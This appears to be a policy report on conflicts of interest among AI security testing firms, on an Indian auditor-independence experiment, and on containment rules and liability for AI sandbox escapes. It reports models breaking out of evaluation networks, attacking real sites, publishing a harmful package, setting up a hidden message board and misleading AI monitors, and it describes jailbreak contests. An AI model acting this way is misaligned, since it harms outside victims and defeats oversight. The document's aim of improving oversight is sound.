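|---|---|---|
| Risk score when the model reasons before answering | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score when it answers directly | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Harmless requests refused, when it reasons first | 8.0% | 12.5% |

Scale's opening summary gives only the first row and adds that the result beats many leading models. The other two rows, which appear further down, are less impressive. The trained model is still riskier when it answers directly than the untrained one was when it reasoned first, and it refuses about 22 more of the 500 harmless requests. Scale deserves credit for publishing these figures, but its summary makes the repair look better than the full results do.

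A firm that writes both the test and the training data may also teach a model to pass the test without making it much safer. Scale has some evidence against this from another of the four risks, in which a model sorts people by traits it has guessed, such as religion. After training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 59% of such requests, up from 8%. It declined 54% in two areas that the training data had not covered, so most of what it learned carried over. The computing for the training cost about $186, so almost any developer could afford to improve its scores if it had a suitable test and training data, which Scale sells.

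Gray Swan may soon be in the same position in its own ranking. Its list of changes for 2 December includes a new prompt injection result for "Gray Swan Cygnet", a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL that the firm apparently modified itself. Gray Swan's version looks better by comparison when the original model scores worse. The same list mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta contributed to a test that ranks its competitors.

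### A public competition that supplies the products

Many of Gray Swan's attacks come from the Arena, a series of contests in which members of the public try to make AI models break their rules. The firm has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and awarded $171,800, participants tried to produce 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as revealing another patient's medical record. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The firm kept the models anonymous during the contest, which stopped participants from going easy on companies they liked or singling out ones they disliked.

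The UK AI Security Institute hosted the event, according to The Decoder, and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it. The institute was a partner with nothing to sell, but the developers were helping to pay for attacks on their own models, and their interests were mixed. They had an interest in learning about weaknesses before criminals did, but also in results that didn't single them out.

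The Decoder accurately reported that every system tested had failed to uphold its own security rules, but the size of the contest made this almost inevitable. Each model faced about 82,000 attempts on average, so even one that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would have failed about eight times. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. That rate is more informative, although it also depends on the skill and persistence of the participants, who had no reason to report attacks that didn't work.

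Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* tells buyers that research from the Arena "directly trains the models inside Shade and Cygnal". The Arena's contests therefore serve as research, advertising and a source of material for two products. This gives Gray Swan a reason to keep the best attacks to itself. If it published a new attack at once, every developer could defend against it and Cygnal would lose an advantage. Delaying publication can also protect users until developers have fixed a flaw, so outsiders can't easily tell why the firm has delayed. To find out, they would need to know how soon it tells affected developers that aren't its customers, and it is not clear whether anyone tracks that.

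### When a developer or security vendor owns the tester

OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software lets companies test the applications they build with AI models, though the deal was not yet final. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools and that it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for workplace AI agents. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* put Promptfoo's last valuation at about $119 million. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide now directs software developers to Promptfoo for open-source testing, which suggests that the two companies are already working together.

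Promptfoo mostly does a different job from Irregular, because its users test their own products rather than unreleased models. But many of those users choose between OpenAI's models and its competitors', and OpenAI would benefit if its own did better in the tests. Promptfoo's staff could give it that advantage without falsifying anything, by adding tests for weaknesses in rival models sooner than tests for weaknesses in OpenAI's. Sacra argues that buyers who use models from several developers often want a tester with no apparent reason to favour any one developer.

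OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo's main tools open source. This is a safeguard because anyone can read the attacks, run them against several models and see which tests the company adds or removes. Promptfoo is therefore easier to check than Gray Swan's tracker, even though OpenAI has a much clearer conflict of interest. The safeguard may not cover whatever OpenAI builds into Frontier. There is no public evidence so far that the purchase has changed any results.

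Sacra lists Protect AI among the neutral alternatives to Promptfoo. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security vendors, bought Protect AI in 2025. A security vendor with no model of its own to defend has little reason to favour one developer over another. But it sells protection against the dangers its tests reveal, so it gains if the tests make all models look risky. A buyer who wants to avoid bias towards one developer may therefore choose a tester whose owner has a reason to exaggerate the risks.

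Scale AI is an intermediate case. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to take its business elsewhere. Google bought mainly training data, and the concern was that Meta might learn a competitor's plans, not that Scale's tests would be biased. Still, the episode is better evidence that customers punish a conflict of interest than anything in the Irregular case, where no customer is known to have left. Meta's stake also makes the missing names in Scale's 2026 results more important, because readers can't tell whether one of Meta's models was among the six.

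Ownership would also affect what the public learns after an accident. In the Irregular case, Anthropic's search exposed a fault that affected its competitors. If a developer owned the tester and used it only for its own models, no outside customer would search the records.

### Whether testing firms profit from alarm

A company that sells tests or protection earns more when buyers are worried. "Attackers are already testing your AI," Gray Swan tells potential customers. Oathout and colleagues open their article on red-teaming with a week in November 2026 when outages disrupted Microsoft's email, American flights and several large banks. They acknowledge that neither AI nor a computer attack was responsible, then ask the reader to imagine someone causing such a week on purpose. The outages have no bearing on Scale's test results, but they help make the subject feel urgent.

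The way a firm reports a true number can have the same effect. If a model gives way to 5% of attacks (an invented figure) and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds is about 54%. The higher number is often more relevant, because real attackers try repeatedly, but it is also better for sales. Gray Swan's chart for prompt injection gives the chance of success within 1, 10 and 15 attacks, and the press reported the figure for 15. For chemical and biological weapons, though, the tracker's front page shows the chance for a single attempt, which is the least alarming choice available.

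Testing firms can reply that their customers are experts who would notice inflated findings. This argument is convincing for private tests of a developer's own model. Gray Swan's clients, for example, receive transcripts they can reproduce, so a developer can repeat an attack rated severe and dispute the rating if the attack proves trivial. A firm that often exaggerated would soon annoy its few customers.

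The reply works less well for public claims, because the security manager of an ordinary company may have nobody who can judge an attack on an AI model, and journalists usually see only the summary. Even expert customers have little reason to correct some errors. A developer has good reason to object to a result that makes its model look too dangerous, but little reason to object to one that makes it look too safe, or to an exaggerated result for a competitor.

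This matches what little evidence there is. The most alarming material from Gray Swan and Scale appears in marketing aimed at a wide range of companies. Irregular, which sells mainly to a few large developers, played down what the break-ins revealed about the models. A firm that relied on frightening the public would have emphasized it. Oathout and colleagues also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. That standard suits developers, who want their models to be useful, and a firm interested only in alarm would have no reason to adopt it.

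## An experiment in Gujarat on auditors paid by those they audit

Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and studied 473 factories, most of them textile plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, as AI developers do with security testing firms.

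### How factories bought their audits

In 1996, a court ordered highly polluting factories in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each factory in the study's category hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

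These safeguards did not work. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but factories paid about $480 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Factories wanted reports that kept the regulator away, so a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more work. The regulator distrusted the reports and made little use of them.

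### The four changes

The researchers randomly selected about half the factories for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use it.
- **Payment from a central pool:** auditors received a fixed fee of about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit. The researchers raised the money.
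- **Repeat measurements:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay linked to accuracy:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned $700. The average stayed at $900.

The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at some of these factories, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

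### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the ordinary system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. For dust in chimney gases, auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. This clustering is suspicious because a reading just under the limit keeps a factory out of trouble and looks more believable than a very low one.

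The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them. This suggests that at least part of the improvement came from the change in incentives, rather than from more honest firms joining the new system.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator usually reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four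 economists' research network, gives the fall as 28% for air and water pollutants, but Duflo and colleagues found only a small and statistically uncertain change in air pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped just when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for linking pay to accuracy, but other things may have changed at the same time.

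The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, including what factories spent on reducing pollution. The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per factory. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them.

### What Gujarat adopted

In 2015, Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state and set a fixed fee for factories to pay. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, reports that the regulator had still not introduced repeat measurements on site. Officials checked the written reports themselves instead. They did not explain why, but 3ie suggests that money, staff and the influence of existing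 auditors may have been obstacles.

This is a warning for anyone who wants to copy the reform. Changing how auditors get work costs little once the software exists, but repeat measurements cost money every year and embarrass people. They are also the only part of the reform that directly reveals false reports, and without them nobody can tell whether the other parts still work.

The Indian states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the model but did not adopt it. Neither had a system of outside auditors to build on, whereas a court had already required one in Gujarat. AI testing is in a similar position to those two states, because most of it is still voluntary.

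### A testing firm as auditor and as polluter

The experiment dealt with false findings about a customer, which an AI security testing firm could also produce, for example by understating how dangerous a model is. But the break-ins of 2026 concerned the testers' own conduct. Nobody has shown that Irregular gave its customers false scores, and a different way of choosing and paying the firm would not by itself have closed its internet connection.

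Random assignment and a fixed fee could even make containment worse, because a firm that gets its jobs by lottery could save money on checks without the risk of losing customers after a break-in. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive to cut costs, which is one reason the researchers combined the fee with repeat measurements. A similar scheme for AI security testing would also need to exclude firms with serious containment failures from the lottery, at least until they fixed the problem.

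For containment, a testing firm is more like the factories than the auditors. It does something useful that can harm outsiders, and it has reason to understate the harm. The closest equivalent of the Gujarat reform would therefore be an inspector whom the firm neither chooses nor pays, and who tries without warning to break out of its evaluation environments. After its break-ins, Irregular reported on its own containment and announced no outside review, so it was checked even less than a factory under Gujarat's old system.

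Inspections would also need to have consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the factories, so an accurate audit could be very expensive for a polluter. No authority is known to have used a comparable power against an AI testing firm, and no customer is known to have left Irregular, so an accurate inspection report might change very little.

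It is also unclear how common false findings about AI models are, because nobody has published a figure comparable to the 29% from Gujarat. The researchers could calculate that figure only because they sent someone to measure the same chimneys and drains again. A similar figure for AI tests would be worth having before anyone redesigns the market. A research funder could pay a second tester to check a random sample of published results and see whether the errors tend to favour the customer.

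### Which of the four changes could be copied

| Change | In tests of a model | In checks of a tester's containment |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Possible for some tests, but few firms are qualified | Easier, because ordinary security firms could do much of the work |
| Payment from a central pool | Possible, with fees that depend on the size of the job | Possible |
| Repeat checks | Easy for the scoring of transcripts, harder for whole tests | Well suited |
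| Pay linked to accuracy | A poor fit, because the true answer is usually unknown | Possible, using faults planted on purpose |

Repeat checks are the best place to start. Unlike a factory, which may run cleaner on the day of a visit, a model can keep exactly the same weights between two tests. But repeating an AI test is otherwise much harder than taking another water sample. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers, notes that many tests rely on unpublished prompts and particular technical settings, and that small differences can change the result substantially. A second tester also needs access to the model, often before its release, when the first tester may have had only a few days with it.

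Two honest testers can also get different results by chance. If a model solves a task half the time and each tester runs it ten times, their totals will differ by three or more about 26% of the time. A checker would therefore need many runs before accusing anyone of a false report, and in cyber evaluations each extra run is another opportunity for a break-in.

Rereading transcripts avoids most of these problems. A second team can check a random sample of finished runs to see whether the model solved the task, cheated or contacted any real system. This requires no new attack and no access to the model. It would not reveal whether the first tester had chosen easy tasks or given the model poor tools, so someone would still have to repeat a few complete tests.

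Linking pay to accuracy would be the hardest change to copy. Gujarat paid auditors by a formula that took the colleges' measurement as the truth. But when one tester finds a dangerous ability that another misses, the first is probably right, because a failed search doesn't prove that the ability is absent. Paying testers to agree would penalize the one who looked harder. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for the inspection secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. A developer could plant a known weakness in a copy of its model, and a containment inspector's employer could leave a connection open in a practice network.

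Random assignment needs a pool of qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more volunteered than the experiment could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI, and that these staff specialise in different dangers. A lottery between two or three firms would still stop a developer from rewarding leniency with the next contract, as long as the developer bought no other services from the same firm. The shortage is less serious for containment, because many ordinary security companies know how to look for a way out of a network.

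### Who would pay and who would assign

Even if payment by result is forbidden, an auditor's findings can still affect whether the client hires it again, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors avoid relying heavily on any one client. In other fields, the usual threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but they concede that this may be too strict for a market with so few customers.

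They list other possible sources of money: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large companies that use AI in sensitive work, and a levy on the whole industry. They recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence, and they cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few studies available. In January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

A levy would be closest to the arrangement tested in Gujarat. A pool that paid for 40 tests a year at $500,000 each (invented figures) would need $20 million, or $4 million from each of five developers. The developers would still provide the money, but none of them could withhold it from a particular tester. Someone other than the developers would have to run the pool, because an industry body they controlled could favour lenient testers.

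Insurers are a more interesting choice for containment than for tests of models. An insurer that had to compensate the victims of a break-in would want to know whether the testing firm's network was really closed. This works only if victims can claim compensation and insurers are willing to sell the cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers pulling back from AI risks. Some of the idea's supporters also have a financial interest in it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* names the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, among the funders of Brundage's institute, and two of the proposal's other authors work for that company.

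The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could assign testers. It would be a nonprofit with government backing that sets standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. One way they suggest inspecting audits is to have a separate auditor repeat them with the same access, which is very close to what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But under the American model, companies choose their own auditors, so copying it would not be enough to end that conflict of interest.

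Legislation so far has let customers choose their auditors. A law that Illinois enacted in 2026 will require the largest AI developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Each developer must hire its own auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, an earlier version of the bill exempted the audit fee from the ban on financial interests, since an auditor hired by its client could hardly work without that exemption.

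Gujarat's old system also looked sound on paper. Illinois improves on it by requiring publication and a lead auditor's signature, which make a false report riskier for the person who signs it. But the auditor will still know who decides on next year's contract. The audits will examine whether developers comply with the law, not whether outside testing firms run their networks safely. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* adds that the law leaves open who will perform the audits. Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reported in August that other state and federal lawmakers were also proposing outside auditors, so later laws could still select auditors differently.

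### Objections to central assignment

A tester that has worked with a developer for years knows its models and tools, and a newcomer may spend most of a short test learning them. Replacing the tester would therefore lose more expertise than replacing an auditor in Gujarat, where auditors measured the same few pollutants at every factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A three-year assignment would preserve much of the expertise and still prevent the developer from extending it as a reward, though it would also give the two companies time to become friendly.

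Central assignment could also delay a release. A new tester has to sign confidentiality agreements, pass security checks and set up its systems, and developers often want results within days. The tester can do most of this before a model is ready if the draw takes place early enough. Delays would be harder to avoid when a test needs rare expertise and the assigned firm is busy.

Developers also have a good reason to refuse some testers, since they would be giving an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off, to a company they had not chosen. After July 2026, a developer might reasonably have refused to use Irregular until someone had inspected its network. The assigning body could let each developer reject one firm from a short list, with written reasons. That would deal with genuine concerns, but it would also let a developer remove its harshest critic, so the body would need to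 watch for firms that several developers kept rejecting.

A fixed fee may discourage firms from developing better tests. Pollution auditors can use the same methods for years, but AI testers constantly need harder scenarios. Today, a firm that invents a better test can win more customers. Under a lottery, it would pay to develop the test and might get no more work than its rivals, unless the pool also paid for research.

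Reputation may not be a substitute for these measures, even in a market with so few firms. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

Most of these objections are weaker if central assignment covers only some of the tests. Developers could keep hiring the firms they know, while a lottery selected one model release in five for a second test by an assigned firm. The developer wouldn't learn which releases were selected until its usual tester had submitted its results. That tester would have a reason to be accurate every time, much as Gujarat's auditors did when one reading in five was repeated. The developer would have to delay the selected releases by a few days or let the second report come out after the launch.

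## Rules for running dangerous tests safely and reporting failures

However testers are chosen and paid, they need to know how to keep a test contained and whom to warn when a model gets out. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, three US agencies and the Australian government published rules on both. None of the rules is law, and only Anthropic has an obvious way to punish a testing firm that breaks them, which is to stop giving it models.

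### The ten American practices

The US government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the government's current name for advanced AI. The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, including testing firms.

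| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and keeping evidence; 6. Stopping the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

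The first practice is containment. Where possible, an agent should be able to reach only addresses on a strict list, and its traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. The agencies also recommend single-use machines and limits on communication between agents, which might have hindered the hidden message board that OpenAI's models set up. Testers should define the task's limits and build a quick way to cut an agent off. They should also expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit wrong settings, whereas Irregular stressed how rarely its models had gone astray.

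A list of permitted addresses can still be unsafe if a model can use a site on it to publish something harmful. Testers often want a model to download software, so they might well include PyPI, the Python registry where Claude Mythos 5 published its harmful package. PyPI uses different addresses for uploads and downloads, so a tester could block uploads and still allow downloads. GitHub uses the same address for both, which makes it harder to allow safely.

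Checking the monitors matters because testers mostly use AI to watch AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI systems for this (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). These systems can be misled by a model's excuses, as some of Anthropic's new monitors were when Anthropic tested them on Mythos 5's attack.

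The agencies also want developers to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics ask why developers rely on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. The criticism is reasonable for containment, which ordinary security firms could check.

Hoefer reports that after an incident, the agencies want testers to preserve evidence in tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. Testers should then strengthen their controls before they resume. Executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. Irregular's chief executive said the firm closed the known connection within a day. That may well be true, but a day is little time to look for other connections, and the firm's audit was still going on more than two weeks later.

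### What counts as an incident, and who hears about it

The agencies define an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the limits an operator set, whether or not it affects an outsider. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Under these definitions, Irregular would have had an incident or near-miss to report the first time a model contacted a public website from the company's supposedly closed network, even if the model only read a page.

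It is less clear who would have had to report it. The definition refers to limits set by "the operator", but in Irregular's tests the developer wrote the prompt and Irregular ran the network. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, but does not include testing firms in that group.

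The ninth practice makes notifying the government voluntary, but according to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. Hoefer mentions no penalty for failing to report, and the demand concerns developers, so a testing firm could still let its customer decide whether to notify the government.

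California has a binding reporting law, but KQED reported that it did not cover OpenAI's sandbox escape. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the known break-ins from Irregular's environments caused either.

### Australia's guidance and Anthropic's requirements

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, covers tests in which an agent has tools, credentials or network access, or has its safeguards turned off. It is written mainly for the executives who authorise such tests. They should have staff work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, give it credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is roughly what AISI did when it left internet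 access open.

Anthropic has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the practices listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test runs in a hardened environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The tester keeps the keys for that connection outside the environment and verifies the whole setup before every evaluation.

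The tester also has the model attack the test environment before the real test. The model first reads the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the model closely, and the environment has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second closed environment.

This check would suit the Irregular failure, because a model told to escape would probably have tried the target machines and any credentials it found. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the environment is secure. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded (an invented rate), a trial of 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of missing the escape route, while a job of 3,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of finding it. Anthropic therefore recommends longer testing when the evaluation will involve many runs.

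Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, since models that reach a dead end often look beyond the intended target. They must keep checking during long runs, because conditions can change. The target machine in Irregular's environment shut itself down after 24 hours, which a check at the start would not have caught.

Prompts must state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the network. An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. The limits must also cover everything the model can reach. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's test identified the permitted targets and put several systems off limits, but did not explain how the models could use the live internet.

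A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the test.

Anthropic says it follows these practices itself. It had resumed outside cyber evaluations by 31 August, at most 39 days after halting them. It does not say whether Irregular was among the testers that resumed, how it checks that testers comply or what happens if they don't. It admits that its earlier security work had missed outside evaluations "above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. The published practices do not require notifying Anthropic, the victims or the public after a failure.

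### OpenAI's review and Irregular's white paper

OpenAI's planned review of outside testing covers notice of incidents. In August the company said it would also review how it identifies risky tests, judges requests for internet access, handles credentials and decides when a test must stop. It listed these as subjects for review and did not set requirements for testers. OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. Common rules would help a firm like Irregular, which might otherwise have to follow a different procedure for each customer on a 72-hour deadline.

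Irregular's promised white paper does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The Record noted in August that the firm had given no publication date. The firm has published a different paper with the research organisation RAND and other co-authors. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes that paper as an agenda for the whole field, with themes such as policy frameworks and cooperation between government and industry. The white paper does not yet commit Irregular to anything, and once published it would bind the firm only if the firm wrote the standards into its contracts.

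### Which rules would have changed the Irregular case

The most useful rule is Anthropic's requirement to verify the network before every evaluation and have the model try to escape, which would probably have prevented the break-ins. A gateway with a strict list would also have prevented them, if both the target machines and the model's own machine had to use it. Only requiring a closed network would probably have changed nothing, because Irregular says it never meant to provide internet access.

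Live monitoring of network traffic would have caught the failure soonest, possibly during the January break-in, before the incidents in April and May.

Only the American practices on evidence and reporting would have helped produce a fuller report. If Irregular had kept a proper record and written an after-action report, it would have had the dates and counts that its post-mortem lacked. But a voluntary practice does not override a confidentiality clause, so developers would have to give testers a contractual right to publish basic facts about an accident, with a deadline for doing so.

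| Rule | Who enforces it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The ten US practices | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| White House demand for disclosure | A federal task force, which was still designing its process in October | No known penalty |
| Australian guidance | Nobody | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's requirements for testers | Anthropic | No published penalty, but it could withhold its models |
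| OpenAI's review | OpenAI, once it sets requirements | Not yet known |
| Irregular's promised remedies | Irregular, unless its contracts include them | Customers could complain or leave |
| US hacking law | Prosecutors, and victims who sue | Criminal penalties or damages |
| Data breach laws | Mainly regulators | Fines or orders, and damages in some places |

### Hacking law when nobody intended an attack

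The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, so accidental access is not a crime under the Act. Victims can also sue if they meet its conditions, usually losses of at least $5,000 within a year. An AI agent cannot itself be the defendant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises an appeals court's view that an agent can't violate hacking law but its user might.

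The law firm advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (Alston & Bird, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If someone orders an agent to break into a system, courts will probably treat the agent as a tool. If someone gives a capable agent broad instructions, the question is whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for that person to have acted knowingly. A case is hardest to prove if the agent does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Anthropic's tests seem closest to the second situation, since Anthropic told models to attack and set no limits on where they could look, although it meant them to attack only simulated machines.

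Experts disagree about whether prosecutors could win such a case. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under the current law. Ohm's comparison assumes that a court would treat an AI agent like an employee. A company can be liable for what its employees knowingly do, but it is an open question whether a court would treat a model's written reasoning as the company's knowledge. The answer would matter a great deal in the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote that its target was real and continued.

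Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around the problem in *AI Gone Rogue*. One part of the CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off a model's safeguards while it is connected to outside networks could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional, which weakens their argument. Their best precedent is the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread further than he had planned. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's computers, while Irregular and its customers thought they were attacking simulated ones.

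Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that this requires a defendant to believe that a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Leaving transcripts unread because there are too many would probably not qualify. Deciding not to look further after staff had seen signs of a break-in might.

Companies will find it harder to claim ignorance as incidents recur. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an accident can say it didn't know. This would help Irregular, whose known incidents came before OpenAI's disclosure in July. Trajectory Labs, whose agents attacked Epoch's website in October, would find it harder to say it didn't know. Still, a company can know that models sometimes break out without knowing that a particular model will, and no court has decided how specific that knowledge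 must be.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Civil claims and data breaches

Victims may do better with a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that victims would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Checking a network for open connections is an easy precaution, so a claim against Irregular looks plausible. Victims could cite the voluntary US practices as evidence of what a careful tester does, although those practices came out months after the break-ins. Victims with only financial losses may have a harder time, because many American courts restrict negligence claims for such losses.

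In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares responsibility for an AI's hacks to responsibility for a tiger whose owner leaves its cage unlocked. Traditional American law is stricter, because the owner of a wild animal usually has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. A similar rule for cyber evaluations would spare victims from having to prove carelessness and give testers a reason to pay for containment. No court is known to have adopted such a rule.

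California no longer lets a company that developed, modified or used an AI system avoid civil liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the claim. Some of the experts who spoke to Johnson think the US Federal Trade Commission could also treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

Data breach laws generally apply whether or not anyone intended the breach, and they put much of the burden on the organisation that was breached. Under EU law, the organisation responsible for personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Every US state has a notification law, but many cover email addresses only when an intruder also gets the passwords. The company whose users' addresses Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded may therefore have had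 to report a breach it did nothing to cause, depending on where it and its users were.

The duties of the tester and the developer are less clear. The stolen data may remain in their transcripts, which could make them responsible for it under privacy law, but no known ruling deals with this situation. Separate US reporting rules for critical infrastructure were still pending in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

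### Why victims are still exposed

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the American guidance for leaving victims exposed. The criticism is fair, although the agencies do want testers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Because the practice is voluntary, victims can't demand either measure, and a reporting channel doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed an incident.

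Testers also need to detect failures quickly to report them quickly. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police were unaware of the problem for more than two months, yet a rule requiring notice within two weeks of detection might have made no difference. A useful rule would also set a deadline for reviewing each test's outgoing connections, so that a tester can't delay notice by failing to look.

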